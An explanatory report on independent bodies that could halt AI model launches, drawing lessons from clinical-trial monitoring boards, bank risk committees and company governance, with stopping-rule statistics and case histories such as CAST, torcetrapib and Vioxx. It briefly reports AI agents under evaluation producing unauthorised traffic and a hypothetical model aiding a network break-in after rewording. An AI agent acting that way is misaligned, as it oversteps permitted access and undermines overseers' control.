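# Independent bodies with power to halt AI launches: lessons from drug trials, banks and technology firms

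## What a body needs in order to stop a launch

An oversight body checks a company's decisions from outside the management line, the chain of people who run the business and answer to its chief executive. A few of these bodies have a power to halt, which lets them delay or stop a product launch, a medical trial or a transaction even when the managers want to go ahead. Drug companies and banks have worked with oversight bodies for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) began working with them later, and people disagree about whether anyone except the managers should be able to hold back a new AI model.

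The people who decide on a launch usually gain from it. Their pay, standing and the value of their shares tend to rise with a successful product, while the harm from a bad one falls largely on other people and often comes later. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the general point that senior managers with no board above them can chase short-term performance and ignore risk. Competition and money already committed add to the pressure to launch. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, recall that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and they argue that capital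 on this scale is a bet on speed.

Companies sometimes halt their own launches. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. But OpenAI was applying its own standard. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it also decides whether the risk exceeds them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as generally true of the leading AI laboratories, which write their own safety commitments, judge whether they have kept them, and do not have to justify the result in any outside forum.

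### Who governs a company

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board sets the broad strategy and chooses the chief executive, who runs the business with the other managers and whom the board can replace. Some countries divide the work between a supervisory board and a management board. Boards give much of their detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who deal with matters such as audit, pay or risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says in its principles of corporate governance that committees monitor and advise, while the whole board is responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. A committee that objects to a launch may therefore have to persuade the other directors.

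An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no other material tie to it. According to the OECD, the usual tests cover family ties, business ties and payments beyond the director's fee, and many countries also limit how long a director can serve and still count as independent. These tests mostly concern independence from management. It is harder to make directors independent of a dominant owner, because a shareholder with most of the votes can generally choose the board and, through it, the managers.

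Technology firms often have share structures that give founders most of the votes, and so the power to choose or remove directors. Founders with a majority of the votes may still not control the whole board. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the company's founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

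Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, this is a for-profit company that also intends to produce a stated public benefit (Justia, *2021 Delaware Code*, 2021). According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance those financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the benefit named in its charter. They could therefore hold back a profitable model for the sake of outsiders without having to show that stockholders would eventually gain.

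The duty to balance is loose, though. Directors satisfy it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This safe harbour protects directors whether they release a model or hold it back. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied it in its first decision on public benefit corporations, analysed in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Members of the public cannot enforce the duty, because only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over it (Delaware Lawyer, 2022).

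### Four kinds of body

On an outside advisory panel, experts who do not work for the company comment on its products or policies. They have less to lose than employees do by disagreeing with a manager. But they also know less about the business, and Schuett and colleagues expect an external board to take longer to get the information it needs.

The members of a board committee are directors, who have legal duties and sit on the board that can dismiss the chief executive. Banks use risk committees of this kind, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of the twelve AI developers it examined had oversight by a board-level risk committee at the end of 2025. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

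An ombudsman is an impartial officer who receives complaints from within an organisation, looks into them and recommends what to do. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists the office's principles as independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Under the association's standards, the ombudsman reports to the highest possible level and holds no other post that would compromise the role. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe can therefore raise the concern without going through the manager who wants to launch. The ombudsman can take the concern to more senior people but usually cannot order a halt.

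A monitoring board is a group of independent experts who follow one activity, reviewing results as they come in and judging them against rules agreed beforehand. The model is the data safety monitoring board (DSMB) of a clinical trial. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a team inside each laboratory with an employee's access, independent funding and authority to halt a defined set of actions.

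Many companies also have internal safety groups, which are easy to confuse with these bodies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, so it is part of management. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Internal auditors are employees too, but they report directly to the board, an arrangement that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) presents as supporting their independence. They check whether the company's controls work but do not decide whether to launch.

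### Advice, delay and halt

Management can decide whether to follow an advisory body's recommendations, but the company must carry out a binding decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a body to have control if it can stop a system, but not if it can only make recommendations or request a delay.

An advisory panel can put pressure on a company even though its advice isn't binding. Its members can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave. A binding order from an outside board can lack force because it usually rests on a contract, which may allow the directors to override the order. If the company defies it, Schuett and colleagues observe, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. They think legally binding decisions would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to arrange for a body made up of the company's own employees.

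A delay holds a launch for a fixed period and lapses unless someone renews it. A halt stays in force until the body lifts it or a higher authority overrides it. A delay costs less and may be enough when tests are unfinished, but managers who disagree with it can wait for it to lapse. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal and a published record of every override.

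The people who can approve a launch can also be different from those who can halt it. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. If such a committee does nothing, an approved launch goes ahead.

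### The five questions

Two bodies with the same title can have very different chances of stopping a launch. Most of the difference depends on who appoints and removes the members, who funds the body, what the members see and when, what they can order, and who outside the company acts if managers ignore them.

The rules for removing members matter as much as the rules for appointing them, because a chief executive who can replace a member after an unwelcome decision has little need to argue against it. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason for any removal, and would not allow removal over the substance of a decision. They would also let the body choose its own new members, because a company that fills every vacancy can change the body's direction over time.

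A company that funds its own overseer has a less visible form of leverage over it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reduces this leverage by paying several years' funding in advance into a trust that supports its Oversight Board. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and have all participating AI laboratories pay into an independently managed common fund, so that no laboratory pays its own overseers.

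The OECD notes that even directors do not usually have the same information as managers, and it recommends giving directors access to people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer. A company can withhold a finding, deliver it late or leave it deep in a long document, even without intending to mislead anyone. Sometimes managers do not yet understand the finding themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. An overseer relying on management's reports would probably not have known sooner.

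Whether a body can order a halt in time depends on how early its authority begins. Release is the last of many decisions, and by then the company has spent the money and may have announced the date. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let an overseer stop large training runs and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment, as well as releases. The body also cannot respond to an emergency if its members can meet only when the company calls them together.

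In banking, outside help can come from a supervisor, who can question a bank, then warn it, then give it an order. A bank that ignores the warning knows an order may follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no AI laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything.

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model on 1 June. On 20 May its testers find that if a novice rewords a request for help breaking into a hospital's computer network, the model helps in 6 of 50 attempts. The internal safety group asks for six more weeks. The chief executive has promised the model to a large customer and wants to add a filter and keep the date. Larkfield has a committee of three independent directors, and its charter lets them delay any launch for thirty days.

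The founder holds 55% of the votes and can replace all three directors at the next shareholders' meeting. Larkfield pays their fees, and its finance chief must approve any outside expert they want to hire. On 30 May they receive a short summary of how well the filter performs, with the original test result in an appendix. They can order the delay, but the full board can lift it by a simple majority, and no one outside Larkfield would find out. The committee might still stop this launch, but its members would have to notice the appendix, agree on what it means within two days and accept that they may lose their seats.

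Now suppose the testers send the committee their results the day they get them, the members have fixed terms and their own budget, and any decision to lift a delay goes at once to a regulator who can reimpose the delay. The committee can still delay a launch by only thirty days, but the chief executive has to persuade three people who have seen the test results, can pay someone to check the filter, and will keep their seats whatever they decide.

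### The case for and the case against

Supporters of an independent body with power to halt launches argue first that those who gain from a launch have a conflict of interest, so they should not be the only people able to stop it. A further check may be worth having even where it partly duplicates others. Schuett and colleagues describe an ethics board as an additional layer of defence, which they think is warranted when the stakes are high, and they consider binding powers a more credible commitment to safety than advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a commercial argument that a hospital or a bank can adopt an AI system faster if it can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it.

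The first objection to giving a committee this power is that it blurs accountability. Managers may treat the committee's silence as approval, and after an accident the two can blame each other. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work. The second objection is delay. Customers wait for a product that may turn out to be safe, and a company that pauses alone can lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on, which leaves the world no safer. The third is capture, in which the overseers come to share the company's view. They depend on the company for access, and the people able to judge an advanced model have often worked for an AI laboratory or will do so later. The company can still cite a captured body as evidence of caution, which critics call ethics washing.

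## How a clinical-trial monitoring board decides to stop a trial

A clinical trial gives one group of people a new treatment and another group a placebo or the usual care, usually assigning people at random. The sponsor, the company or institute that runs and pays for the trial, has money and reputation at stake, much as a company does before a launch. Evidence about harm arrives while people are still taking the treatment, so somebody has to review the results during the trial. If the sponsor's own staff did this, they might play down bad signs, and what they learned could change how they ran the rest of the trial.

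In 1967 a group of outside advisers, chaired by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg, recommended to the US National Heart Institute that a formal committee review a trial's results while it was under way. The advisers reasoned that trials had to watch their results to keep participants safe, but that nobody close to a trial could be fully objective about them. Some trials had used monitoring committees earlier in the decade, but the Greenberg report, as it became known, was the first to set out the idea formally, according to the history in the Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA, which decides whether drugs can go on sale in the United States, calls these boards data monitoring committees.

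The Coronary Drug Project was one of the first large trials to work with a monitoring committee. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* reports that between 1966 and 1969 the trial enrolled 8,341 men who had had a heart attack and randomly assigned them to six groups. Neither the men nor their doctors knew who was taking a placebo, but staff at the centre that collected the data did, and they alerted the committee if something unexpected turned up between meetings.

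For two decades most boards monitored publicly funded trials that mainly measured patient survival. Drug companies began using boards in the 1990s. Boards now also monitor trials in newborns and people with rare diseases, and some oversee a company's whole programme of trials for one product.

### Which trials need a board

American regulations require a board only for research on emergency patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, the FDA strongly recommends a board if participants risk death or serious illness. A very short trial may end before a board could usefully meet, so the agency suggests pausing it before each dose increase or appointing a single independent monitor.

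The FDA's final guidance dates from March 2006. The agency published a draft replacement in February 2024, but in mid-2026 it still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect. Even final guidance is mostly advice, and "should" in it means that something is recommended.

Many countries also follow a common standard for running trials, E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on technical rules. The main part took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the FDA (2025) published it as final guidance that September. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a sponsor "may consider" setting up a board. Any committee whose work could affect participants' safety should have written procedures, relevant expertise and a way to manage conflicts of interest, and should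 document its decisions.

Public funders are stricter. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a board for trials at several sites that carry potential risk to participants, according to the policy of one of its institutes, the National Institute of Nursing Research. The NIH rules date from 1998. On 2 November 2026 the agency proposed extending its monitoring requirements from trials to all the clinical research it supports, with monitoring in proportion to the risk. Almost two-thirds of that research is not trials, according to the CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Comments on the proposal are due by 6 January 2027.

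### From the charter to the sponsor's reply

A board starts with a charter. Either the sponsor or the board drafts it, and the other agrees to it. The charter lists the questions the board will answer, the data it will see, when it will meet, who can attend and what it can recommend. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before anyone analyses early results, and ideally before the first participant enrols. People who have not seen any results have no reason to bend the rules toward a particular answer. The FDA can also ask to see the charter.

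The sponsor usually appoints the board's members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee, which manages the study and includes investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each site) and other experts. Most members are clinicians who know the disease. At least one is a biostatistician, and an especially risky trial may also need an ethicist. Members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their fee, no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong published or private views on the treatment, because they may not read the data objectively.

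These rules shrink an already small pool of candidates. Researchers who know a treatment well have often worked with its maker, and the FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable people. *Data Safety Monitoring Boards and the Case for Publishing Negative Results* (Inker, 2026) points out that there are also few formal ways to learn the job, and that sponsors often want members who have done it before. A member who hopes to be invited again might hesitate to become known as difficult. The charter offers some protection against more overt pressure. It should state how members can be added or removed and how the board can be disbanded, and in each case how the sponsor will inform the FDA and explain its reasons.

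An independent statistician, who is not a board member and has no vote, prepares the results for the board. The FDA prefers someone from outside the sponsor who has no say in changes to the trial. The statistician also has to know the trial well, since someone who only produces the planned tables may miss an unexpected problem. The board's own biostatistician can question the analysis and ask for further analyses.

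Meetings have two parts. In the open session, the board talks with the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes the FDA about recruitment, dropouts and late data. Everyone except the board members and the independent statistician then leaves, and the board compares the groups' results in a closed session. The written report also has an open and a closed section, and the sponsor receives only the open one.

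The sponsor is not allowed to see results by treatment group while the trial is running, even if the groups are labelled only A and B, because a large difference between them would let most people guess which is which. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing badly could change the main outcome or the number of participants to make a favourable result more likely. Keeping the sponsor from seeing these results also lets it change the trial in response to outside evidence, such as a study of a similar drug, without anyone suspecting that it is reacting to its own data. The monitoring board does see the results, so unlike most overseers it knows more than the managers do, at least about what it has to judge.

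After the closed session, the board makes its recommendation, usually in a single sentence such as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." It can also recommend ending the trial or suspending enrolment until it has resolved a doubt. It can suggest excluding one kind of patient if the risk falls mainly on them, or lowering the dose if that would probably help. When the board wants a change, it gives the sponsor its reasons but only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide, so that the trial can continue if the sponsor says no.

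The sponsor then accepts or rejects the recommendation. It should discuss any unplanned change with the FDA before making it, but should act at once if participants are in immediate danger. If the sponsor stops the trial, it must promptly tell the investigators and regulators why. The ethics committees that approved the trial must also be told. The investigators must tell the participants and arrange their further care.

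### The mathematics of looking early

Boards need rules about early results because chance can produce large differences between groups, especially when there are few data. Statisticians measure a difference by z, which is the difference divided by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If a drug has no effect, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials. Researchers conventionally accept this rate of false alarms and call such results statistically significant at the 5% level.

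The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test at the end of the trial. If a board applies the same test at five equally spaced looks and stops the first time z passes 1.96, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With two looks it is about 8%. The five-look figure is lower than the roughly 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) that independent looks would give, because each look includes all the earlier data.

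A stopping boundary sets a higher threshold for early looks, which keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole trial at about 5%. John Haybittle in 1971 and Richard Peto and colleagues in 1976 suggested a very simple version, in which a board stops early only if z passes 3 and uses the usual 1.96 for the final test. A z above 3 is so rare by chance that the early looks add very little to the overall rate.

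In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping threshold that falls with each look at the data. With K planned looks, the threshold at look k is c × √(K/k), and statisticians choose the constant c so that the overall chance of a false positive is 5%. For five looks c is 2.04. The first threshold is then 4.56, which only an extremely strong result would reach, and the last is 2.04, close to the 1.96 used in a trial with a single analysis.

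This method assumes that the board knows in advance how many times it will look at the data and spaces the looks evenly. Real boards postpone meetings when data come in slowly and call extra ones when something worries them. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets allowed for this by treating the 5% as a budget that the board spends over the trial. The board has to fix in advance only how much of the budget it may have spent by any given point, and the thresholds are then calculated from when it actually looks.

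The table gives the value z must pass at each of five equally spaced looks. The last column uses a Lan–DeMets budget designed to approximate the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

| Look | No correction | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming | Lan–DeMets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
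| 5 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| False alarms over the whole trial | about 14% | slightly over 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the Lan–DeMets method, t is the fraction of the planned information that the trial has collected. It runs from 0 to 1, and in a trial that counts deaths it is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned. For an error budget of a in one direction, the usual spending formula is

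f(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(c/√t)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and c is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability a/2. At t = 1 the formula gives exactly a, so the board has spent the whole budget by the end of the trial. Early on, c/√t is large, so f(t) is close to zero.

A hypothetical trial compares a heart drug with a placebo in two groups of equal size. It will end after 400 deaths, and the board will review the results once before then, after 200. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, which allows a 0.025 probability of falsely finding that the drug helps and the same probability of falsely finding that it harms. With a = 0.025, c is 2.241.

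At the first look, t is 0.5, so c/√t is 2.241/0.707, or 3.17. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.17 with probability 0.00076, so f(0.5) is about 0.0015. The first threshold is 2.96, because z exceeds 2.96 with a probability of about 0.0015 if the drug does nothing.

That leaves 0.0235 in each direction for the final look. The second threshold, calculated by computer, is about 1.97. It would be 1.99 based on the 0.0235 alone, but many of the trials that pass the first threshold by chance would also have passed the second, and the board should not count those twice.

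For a rough test, z is the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all the deaths. Suppose that at the first look 115 people have died on the placebo and 85 on the drug. The difference is 30, the square root of 200 is about 14.1, and z is 2.12. A researcher who tested only once would call that significant, but the board's threshold is 2.96, so the trial goes on. Reaching that threshold would take a split of at least 121 to 79. At the end, with 400 deaths, the drug needs a split of 220 to 180, the same as if the board had never looked early.

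The calculation holds only if the results do not determine when the board looks. If a board sees a z of 2.9 and calls another meeting a week later, the formula does not account for the added chance that random variation will lead it to stop the trial.

A trial does not stop automatically when its results pass a boundary. The FDA expects the board and the sponsor to ask whether they know enough about side effects, how long the benefit lasts and how it varies between kinds of patient. A trial that stops early provides less evidence on these questions. It is also likely to exaggerate the benefit, because boards stop trials when the results look unusually good, and some of that is luck. A split of 121 to 79 suggests that the drug prevents about a third of deaths, but the real effect may well be smaller.

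### Why harm needs less proof

If the early result were reversed, with 115 deaths on the drug and 85 on the placebo, the evidence would be exactly as strong, but a board might well recommend stopping. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit. A charter could, for example, set the threshold for benefit at 2.96 and the threshold for harm at 2, and this result would pass the threshold for harm. A harmless drug would also pass it about 2% of the time at a single look.

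Boards require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, partly because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a board wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may give it to many patients for years, and it becomes hard to run another trial against a placebo. Patients lose less if the board wrongly concludes that a drug is harmful, because the treatment had not yet been shown to work and they still have existing care. Participants agreed to take a drug whose effects were uncertain, and it is hard to justify keeping them on it mainly to strengthen the evidence that it is killing them. Stopping for harm also cannot lead to a false claim that the drug works, so the lower threshold is statistically safe in that respect.

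A low threshold for stopping a trial over harm will end some trials of useful drugs, because boards check repeatedly for many kinds of side effect and some alarms will be false. The FDA therefore makes an exception for a drug that seems to be working. If deaths are falling but strokes appear to be rising, the board may need a precise estimate of the strokes before it can tell whether patients are better off.

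For the same reason, the FDA wants boards to see how well a treatment works even when their main job is safety. Boards also need to compare the groups, because a single serious event usually can't show whether the drug caused it. Older people have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, and only a higher rate in the treated group would suggest the drug is the cause. Boards do not usually review every such event one by one.

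A board can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, when the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Suppose the first 200 deaths include 100 in the drug group and 100 in the control group, and that to succeed, the drug group must have 40 fewer deaths than the control group among the next 200. The chance of this would be only about one in five if the drug reduced the death rate by a quarter, and well under 1% if it had no effect. The board must judge whether a one in five chance justifies exposing more people to the drug, since calculation alone can't settle that. If the trial stops, the board may be giving up on a treatment that works.

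### Why sponsors follow advice they could reject

None of these recommendations binds the sponsor. The FDA says the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to discontinue a trial, and the ICH standard likewise has the board "recommend". Individual trial plans follow the same pattern. *Rationale and design of EXPLORE* describes a trial of heart patients with a completely blocked artery. The board could meet at any time if it suspected a safety problem and could recommend stopping, but the trial's executive committee made all final decisions. *Rationale and design of two randomized sham-controlled trials of catheter-based renal denervation* describes two trials of a procedure on the nerves around the kidneys to lower blood pressure. The board settled its guidelines for judging safety findings before its first review, and its chair sent a written recommendation after each review.

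A monitoring board can only make recommendations, so it has no control by the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues apply to AI laboratories. But a sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop a trial for safety would soon have to deal with people whose powers go beyond giving advice.

Every trial needs the approval of an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. Under the standard published by the European Medicines Agency, the committee can suspend or withdraw that approval during the trial. Its voting members must be independent of the sponsor and the investigators. A monitoring board's recommendation gives the committee a reason to act on a problem it would rarely discover by itself, because it does not normally see results by treatment group.

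A sponsor that owns the drug and pays for the trial can still lose the doctors and patients it needs to continue. Investigators are responsible for their patients' medical care, and the ICH standard allows for an investigator to end or suspend work on a trial without the sponsor's agreement. The investigator must then explain the reasons in detail to the sponsor, the ethics committee and, where the rules require it, the regulator. Participants can also leave at any time without penalty, and investigators should tell them promptly about anything that might affect their willingness to stay.

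The regulator has the strongest powers. The FDA can suspend a drug trial by ordering a clinical hold, even if the sponsor objects. American rules also require the sponsor to investigate when a board's recommendation concerns serious and unexpected side effects, and to report them if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. The FDA advises sponsors to send it every safety recommendation, including those about milder effects. After the trial, it can ask for the minutes of the board's closed sessions and the data the board saw at each meeting. The sponsor will eventually need the FDA's approval to sell the drug, so a company that overruled its board would have to defend that decision to the agency.

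A sponsor that rejects advice to stop also risks lawsuits. The ICH standard does not allow consent forms to release the sponsor or the investigators from liability for negligence. If a participant were harmed after the sponsor rejected the advice, the written recommendation would probably be the most damaging document in the case.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the board's warnings normally reach outside bodies through the sponsor. The board reports to the sponsor or its steering committee, its members must keep the results confidential, and the sponsor or the investigators inform the ethics committees and the FDA. When the FDA wants to talk to a board during a trial, it asks the sponsor to arrange it. A sponsor could therefore delay action by the ethics committees and the FDA by passing on a recommendation late or understating its seriousness. The board's minutes would show what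 had happened, but the FDA normally asks for them only after the trial is over.

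## Trials that monitoring boards stopped, and trials where they failed

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, although nobody had shown that this reduced deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether it did.

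Patients first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and entered the main trial only if the drug suppressed their extra heartbeats. By 30 March 1989, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had begun the first stage, and researchers had randomly assigned 1,727 of them to a drug or a placebo. This selection should have favoured the drugs, since everyone in the main trial had already responded to one.

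The board reviewed the results on 11 April. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the board was surprised to find that, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos. The rough test in the previous section gives a z of 3.85. Drugs with no effect would produce a gap that large about once in 8,000 trials.

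The trial's leaders dropped both drugs that month and announced the result at a press conference on 25 April. Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS' ENKAID, RIKER's TAMBOCOR WILL BE INDICATED ONLY FOR LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS* reports that the manufacturers were to narrow the drugs' labels to life-threatening arrhythmias. Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991, when researchers stopped that part too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* attributes that decision to too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little chance of a long-term benefit.

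*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an article critical of the drug industry, gives a rough estimate of 50,000 deaths a year from this class of drugs in the United States in the 1980s. It also mentions an unpublished early trial in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo.

### ILLUMINATE: a billion-dollar drug ended in a day

CAST had a public sponsor with no drug to sell, but Pfizer had invested nearly $1 billion in torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol. Pfizer's ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone.

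The board reviewed deaths and other major events every month, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). In early November 2006 it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop the trial. On Friday 1 December it counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without, a z of 2.69. In the previous section's hypothetical trial, a z of that size would have been too low to justify stopping early for benefit but high enough to justify stopping for harm.

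Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at seven on Saturday morning, Berenson (2006) reported in the New York Times. Within hours the company had told more than 100 investigators to stop giving the drug. It notified the FDA at four that afternoon and announced soon after nine that evening that it had abandoned torcetrapib. According to Patient Care Online, the analysis reached Pfizer late on Friday, while Pfizer said it learned of the board's advice on Saturday, but on either account the company acted within about a day.

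Nobody at Pfizer had access to the results before 2 December, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), so managers had no time to prepare a more favourable reading of the deaths. The board also reviewed the data every month. If it had met only twice a year, thousands of people might have stayed on torcetrapib until the following spring.

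### VIGOR: a warning the board did not act on

Merck designed the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) to damage the stomach less than older drugs. Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with one of those drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that the trial had no placebo group. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, while the trial was still running.

On 18 November 1999 the board discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" among the patients on Vioxx. The quotation comes from *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), a timeline on a website for people suing Merck. The board let the trial continue, and it ended in March 2000.

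Without a placebo group, nobody could tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them, as aspirin does. Vioxx caused roughly half as much serious stomach damage as naproxen, which was a reason to continue the trial. But whichever explanation was right, patients on Vioxx were having heart attacks that they could have avoided by taking naproxen.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that, in the final count, 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group had heart attacks. With about 4,000 people in each group, that is roughly 20 heart attacks against 4, a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With so few heart attacks, the true effect could be much weaker, but the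 results gave little reason for reassurance.

The published paper left out three of the heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. They happened after the cut-off date for heart data, which was earlier than the one for stomach data. The shorter period made Vioxx look safer. The rheumatologist Thomas Schnitzer told Pharm Exec that the board had decided to look at cardiovascular events and had set the date itself. According to a 2006 press account, however, the board's chair agreed to a plan from Merck.

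According to the same press account, the chair signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board soon after agreeing to the plan. Merck would pay $5,000 a day for 12 days over two years, and it sent a first cheque for $15,000 a few weeks later. The monitoring board had held its last formal meeting, but some patients were still taking the drugs. The chair denied any conflict of interest and said the board had completed its task. A published reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, which defended Merck, also rejected the allegation.

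The contract does not show that money influenced the board's earlier decision. But a chair who can expect work from the sponsor as soon as the meetings end has a reason to stay on good terms with it. *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) calls for members to declare new conflicts at every meeting. That rule would not have covered this contract, which came after the last meeting, but a ban on paid work for the sponsor until some time after the trial would have.

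Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000, but the label carried no warning about heart risks until April 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reported that Merck's directors later paid about $21 million for a review by a former federal judge, which concluded that management had "acted with integrity".

Merck also tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory, and at least one of these trials had no monitoring board. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe an analysis in which patients on Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those on placebo. Merck did not give this analysis to the FDA promptly. The figures it sent in July 2001 left out many deaths that occurred after patients had stopped treatment, and showed 29 deaths among 1,067 people on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. When the FDA raised questions that December, Merck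 did not take them to an ethics committee.

### AstraZeneca: a dispute over a press release

Monitoring boards usually keep their disagreements with a sponsor private. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in its American trial, meaning that vaccinated people fell ill at about a fifth of the rate of those on placebo. The figure was based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*.

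That night the board told AstraZeneca and two government agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the concern public within hours, which Time called unusual. In its letter to the company, the board put the vaccine's efficacy at about 69–74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

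AstraZeneca replied that it had reported a pre-planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. On Thursday it published a fuller analysis that put efficacy at 76% (Paton and Cortez, 2021, *AstraZeneca revises vaccine efficacy down to 76% after criticism of U.S. trial*). This was below the 79% the company had first claimed, but above the board's range, which had an upper limit of 74%.

A difference of three points would hardly change anyone's decision about vaccination. Technology Networks' *An Unforced Error* (2021) quotes one outside expert who was not particularly concerned unless the company had hidden a safety problem, which did not seem to be the case. The public dispute may itself have damaged confidence in a useful vaccine. But the board was right that newer data gave a lower figure, and it got a correction in three days although it had no power to order one.

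### Do early stops exaggerate the benefit?

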